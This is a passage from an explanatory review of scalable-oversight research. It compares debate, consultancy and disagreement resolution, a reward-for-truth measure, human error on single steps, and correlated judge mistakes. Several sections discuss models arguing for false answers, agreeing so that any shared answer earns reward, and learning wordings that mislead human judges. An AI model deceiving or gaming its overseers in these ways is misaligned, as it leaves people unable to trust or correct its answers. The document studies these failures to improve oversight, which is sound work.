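Mainstream judges scored 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy, which is the paper's largest figure. About half of that gap arose because consultancy lowered their scores. Debate raised the scores of both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven points from where they started. Sceptics scored 4.7 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but that difference could easily be chance.

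A lone consultant did the most damage when it argued against a judge who was right. Mainstream judges then kept the correct answer only 39.5% of the time. Adding an opponent protected people against this, which may be a more useful result than the average gain. But their final accuracy on true-or-false claims was still only 70%, while model judges prompted with human-like backgrounds reached 78.5%.

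Judges' prior knowledge can also make an oversight method look better than it is. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues argue in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) that some earlier successes of simple oversight methods probably came partly from people knowing things the models didn't. This advantage will shrink as models improve.

### Measuring the reward for truth

A judge can be highly accurate without providing any oversight. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a judge who believes whatever a model says. If the model picks its own answer and is right 90% of the time, the judge is too, and would be more accurate than many judges who follow a debate. But this judge would reward the model just as much for lying.

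They therefore propose to measure how much better the model does by telling the truth. Let *p*<sub>T</sub> be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer when the model argues for it, and *p*<sub>F</sub> the probability that the judge gives to the false answer when the model argues for that instead. The agent score difference is

ASD = log *p*<sub>T</sub> − log *p*<sub>F</sub>.

If a judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. For a judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

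When two identical debaters speak at the same time, the reward for truth is equivalent to judge accuracy, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever side a given debater takes. The two measures differ in consultancy, where the judge hears only one side. In a small trial with 100 school mathematics problems, debate gave the largest reward for truth, and consultancy gave a smaller reward than having the judge answer without hearing any arguments. The trial used older models, some of which were instructed to argue for false answers, so its results apply to models that have learned to lie only if those models behave like models told to lie.

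Elasky and colleagues' results hold up on a similar measure. In reply to the objection about macro-F1, they calculated the share of correct solutions the judge accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. If acceptance earns one point, this difference is the extra reward a correct solution earns on average, which matters more for training than the judge's overall accuracy. Based on their figures, it was 0.12 to 0.29 higher with debate than with consultancy in the five successful cases.

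### Letting the models settle it themselves

If the judge is too weak to follow an argument between two experts, the experts might do better to resolve their disagreement themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows this idea from human mediation. Two models that have given different answers look for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange lasts up to five turns, after which the judge reads it and gives a final answer.

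The 620 questions were graduate-level and multiple-choice, and exactly one of the two models was right on each. The judges were small models that could answer few of the questions on their own.

| How the judge decided | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| After a debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| After two independent arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% |
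| After disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy of the better model alone | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Across both pairs, judges were right 62.1% of the time with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate. One of the two answers was always right, so guessing would have given 50%. The debates therefore didn't help these judges decide which model to believe, and they judged more accurately from two separate arguments. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate does little to help a judge that can't check what it hears.

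However, we can learn little about judging from the success of disagreement resolution, because the models agreed on an answer at least 96% of the time and the judge adopted that answer in 605 of 607 cases. The judge was close to the one in Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' example who believes everything. Averaged over both pairs, always trusting the better model would have done slightly better, at 64.6%, though a supervisor may not know which model is better. With stronger judges, debate did better by about three points.

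Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest and trying to find the right answer. They also warn of "agreement traps", in which the model that was right abandons its answer. If developers trained models this way, any answer both models settled on would earn a reward, so the models would have little reason to be right as long as they agreed. Debate is meant to prevent this by setting the two models against each other.

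Cooperation between debaters has some theoretical support. Lechner and colleagues treat training as a long series of debates in which the debaters must learn from the verdicts what convinces the judge. They construct a task on which opposed debaters can keep giving wrong answers half the time, however long they train, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

Another example shows what can go wrong when challengers are rated by their worst case. The worst case is a proposer that is always right and cannot lose, against which giving up at once is as good as any other strategy. In the example, the proposer begins with a wrong answer and a weak argument a quarter of the time. If the challenger gives up, that proposer wins every debate and never changes. Rating the challenger only on the debates it could have won solves the problem, and the proposer then gives at most 1.5 wrong answers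 on average, however long training lasts.

### Judging a step on its own

None of these experiments tested whether a person can judge a leaf claim. In the reading and COVID-19 studies, the judge chose an answer to the whole question, and in Elasky and colleagues' work it ruled on a complete solution. Jiang and colleagues' models looked for a crux, but the judge still gave the final answer. Guan and Hou's training trial did reach leaf claims, but language models judged them. The theory of recursive debate depends on people being able to judge a small step correctly, and there is very little evidence on whether they can.

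The available evidence doesn't look encouraging. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes 2020 experiments by Saunders and others in which each person judged an argument after seeing only one step of it. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Judges may need context to assess even a short step. For example, someone who reads "The function returns the right value" without seeing the rest of the code may not know what the right value is.

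Zhang and colleagues work out what such errors do to a person who questions a single model, with no challenger. They assign two numbers to each check. One, *q*, is the highest probability that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly. The other, *c*, is the lowest probability that the person does so. A false claim then passes with probability at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

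Each check has some probability of passing a false claim. The person accepts the claim once the product of these probabilities across the passed checks falls below a chosen limit, such as 5%, and rejects it if any check fails. Extra checks therefore protect against false claims but make it more likely that a true claim will be rejected through human error.

In their example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The schedule has to meet 100 requirements, and the organiser checks one at random each time, so *q* is 99%. For a 5% limit, their formulas give these results if the model always supplies the right records:

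| Chance that a person carries out a check correctly | Checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 332 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 302 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 299 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 299 | 97% |

A good challenger would name the conflict, so the organiser would need to check only one requirement. An organiser who gets each check right 99% of the time would then reach the right verdict 99% of the time, whether or not the schedule is sound. Judges who make mistakes therefore gain even more from a challenger than perfect judges do, provided the challenger points to the right place.

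Splitting a check into smaller ones doesn't always help. Zhang and colleagues compare multiplying two matrices by hand with running five quick random tests of the product. With the error rates they assume, which nobody has measured in people, only the five tests keep both kinds of mistake within the limits they set. If the full multiplication puts half as much load on the person's attention, it also meets the limits.

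They also report simulations in which one model gave an answer with a list of checkable subclaims and a weaker model could challenge them. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of true answers and 15% of false ones without changes. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of true answers and 32% of false ones. The subclaims didn't help when the judge couldn't assess them. The weaker model also chose its own questions and had no fixed checks to run, so the simulations didn't closely match a debate in which a judge rules on leaf claims.

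### Mistakes that people share

Asking more people helps only if their mistakes are independent. If each person misjudges a leaf claim 10% of the time, a majority of 11 people will be wrong about 0.03% of the time. But if the wording misleads 60% of people, the majority will be wrong about 75% of the time.

A proposer that writes its own subclaims can learn which wordings mislead the judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that optimising an AI system concentrates its mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. The paper's blog version adds that debate may fail because it lacks a good way to combine correlated evidence.

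In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) suggests letting the challenger overrule human answers on a limited share of questions. The challenger chooses a rule that picks out at most a fraction *ε* of all questions, and can replace the human answer to any leaf claim that falls under the rule with any other answer. If the debaters have unlimited computation, the proposer can win exactly when it has an argument that survives errors on any such fraction of questions.

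The rule could be far too long to write down, so Irving would use a saved copy of the challenger instead, as in cross-examination. For each question, the copy outputs a decision on whether to reject the human answer, and testing it on a sample of questions shows whether it rejects too many answers. The copy would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard.

How often people are wrong also depends on which questions one counts. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer nearly every debate to those questions. Developers can see which questions come up in debates, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly.

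Wei Dai, a commenter, asked how anyone could measure *ε* when nobody knows the right answers, and worried that few claims would hold up under the rule. For example, if the question is whether a particular program ever stops running, the relevant human answers are a tiny fraction of all possible answers about programs, so the challenger could overrule every one of them. Irving replied to the measurement question by suggesting that larger teams with more expertise and time could check some of the answers. Alternatively, developers could raise *ε* until debate stops being useful for the work at hand, then lower it slightly. He admits that this option "isn't amazing", since it sets *ε* by what keeps debate useful rather than by people's actual error rate.

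Misjudged debates do further harm if models learn from them. Suppose that with a perfect judge, the best possible learner would make *d* mistakes before mastering a task. Lechner and colleagues prove that if the judge gets *k* verdicts wrong, there are tasks on which every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*. Ignoring constant factors, this is about 1,000 mistakes when *d* = 20 and *k* = 50, compared with roughly 100 for the same number of wrong labels in ordinary online learning, where the learner is normally shown the right answer after each attempt.

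They also give a method for cooperating debaters that makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average, which limits the damage. The difference is probably because debaters hear only the verdict, so when a true claim loses, they don't learn that the judge was wrong.
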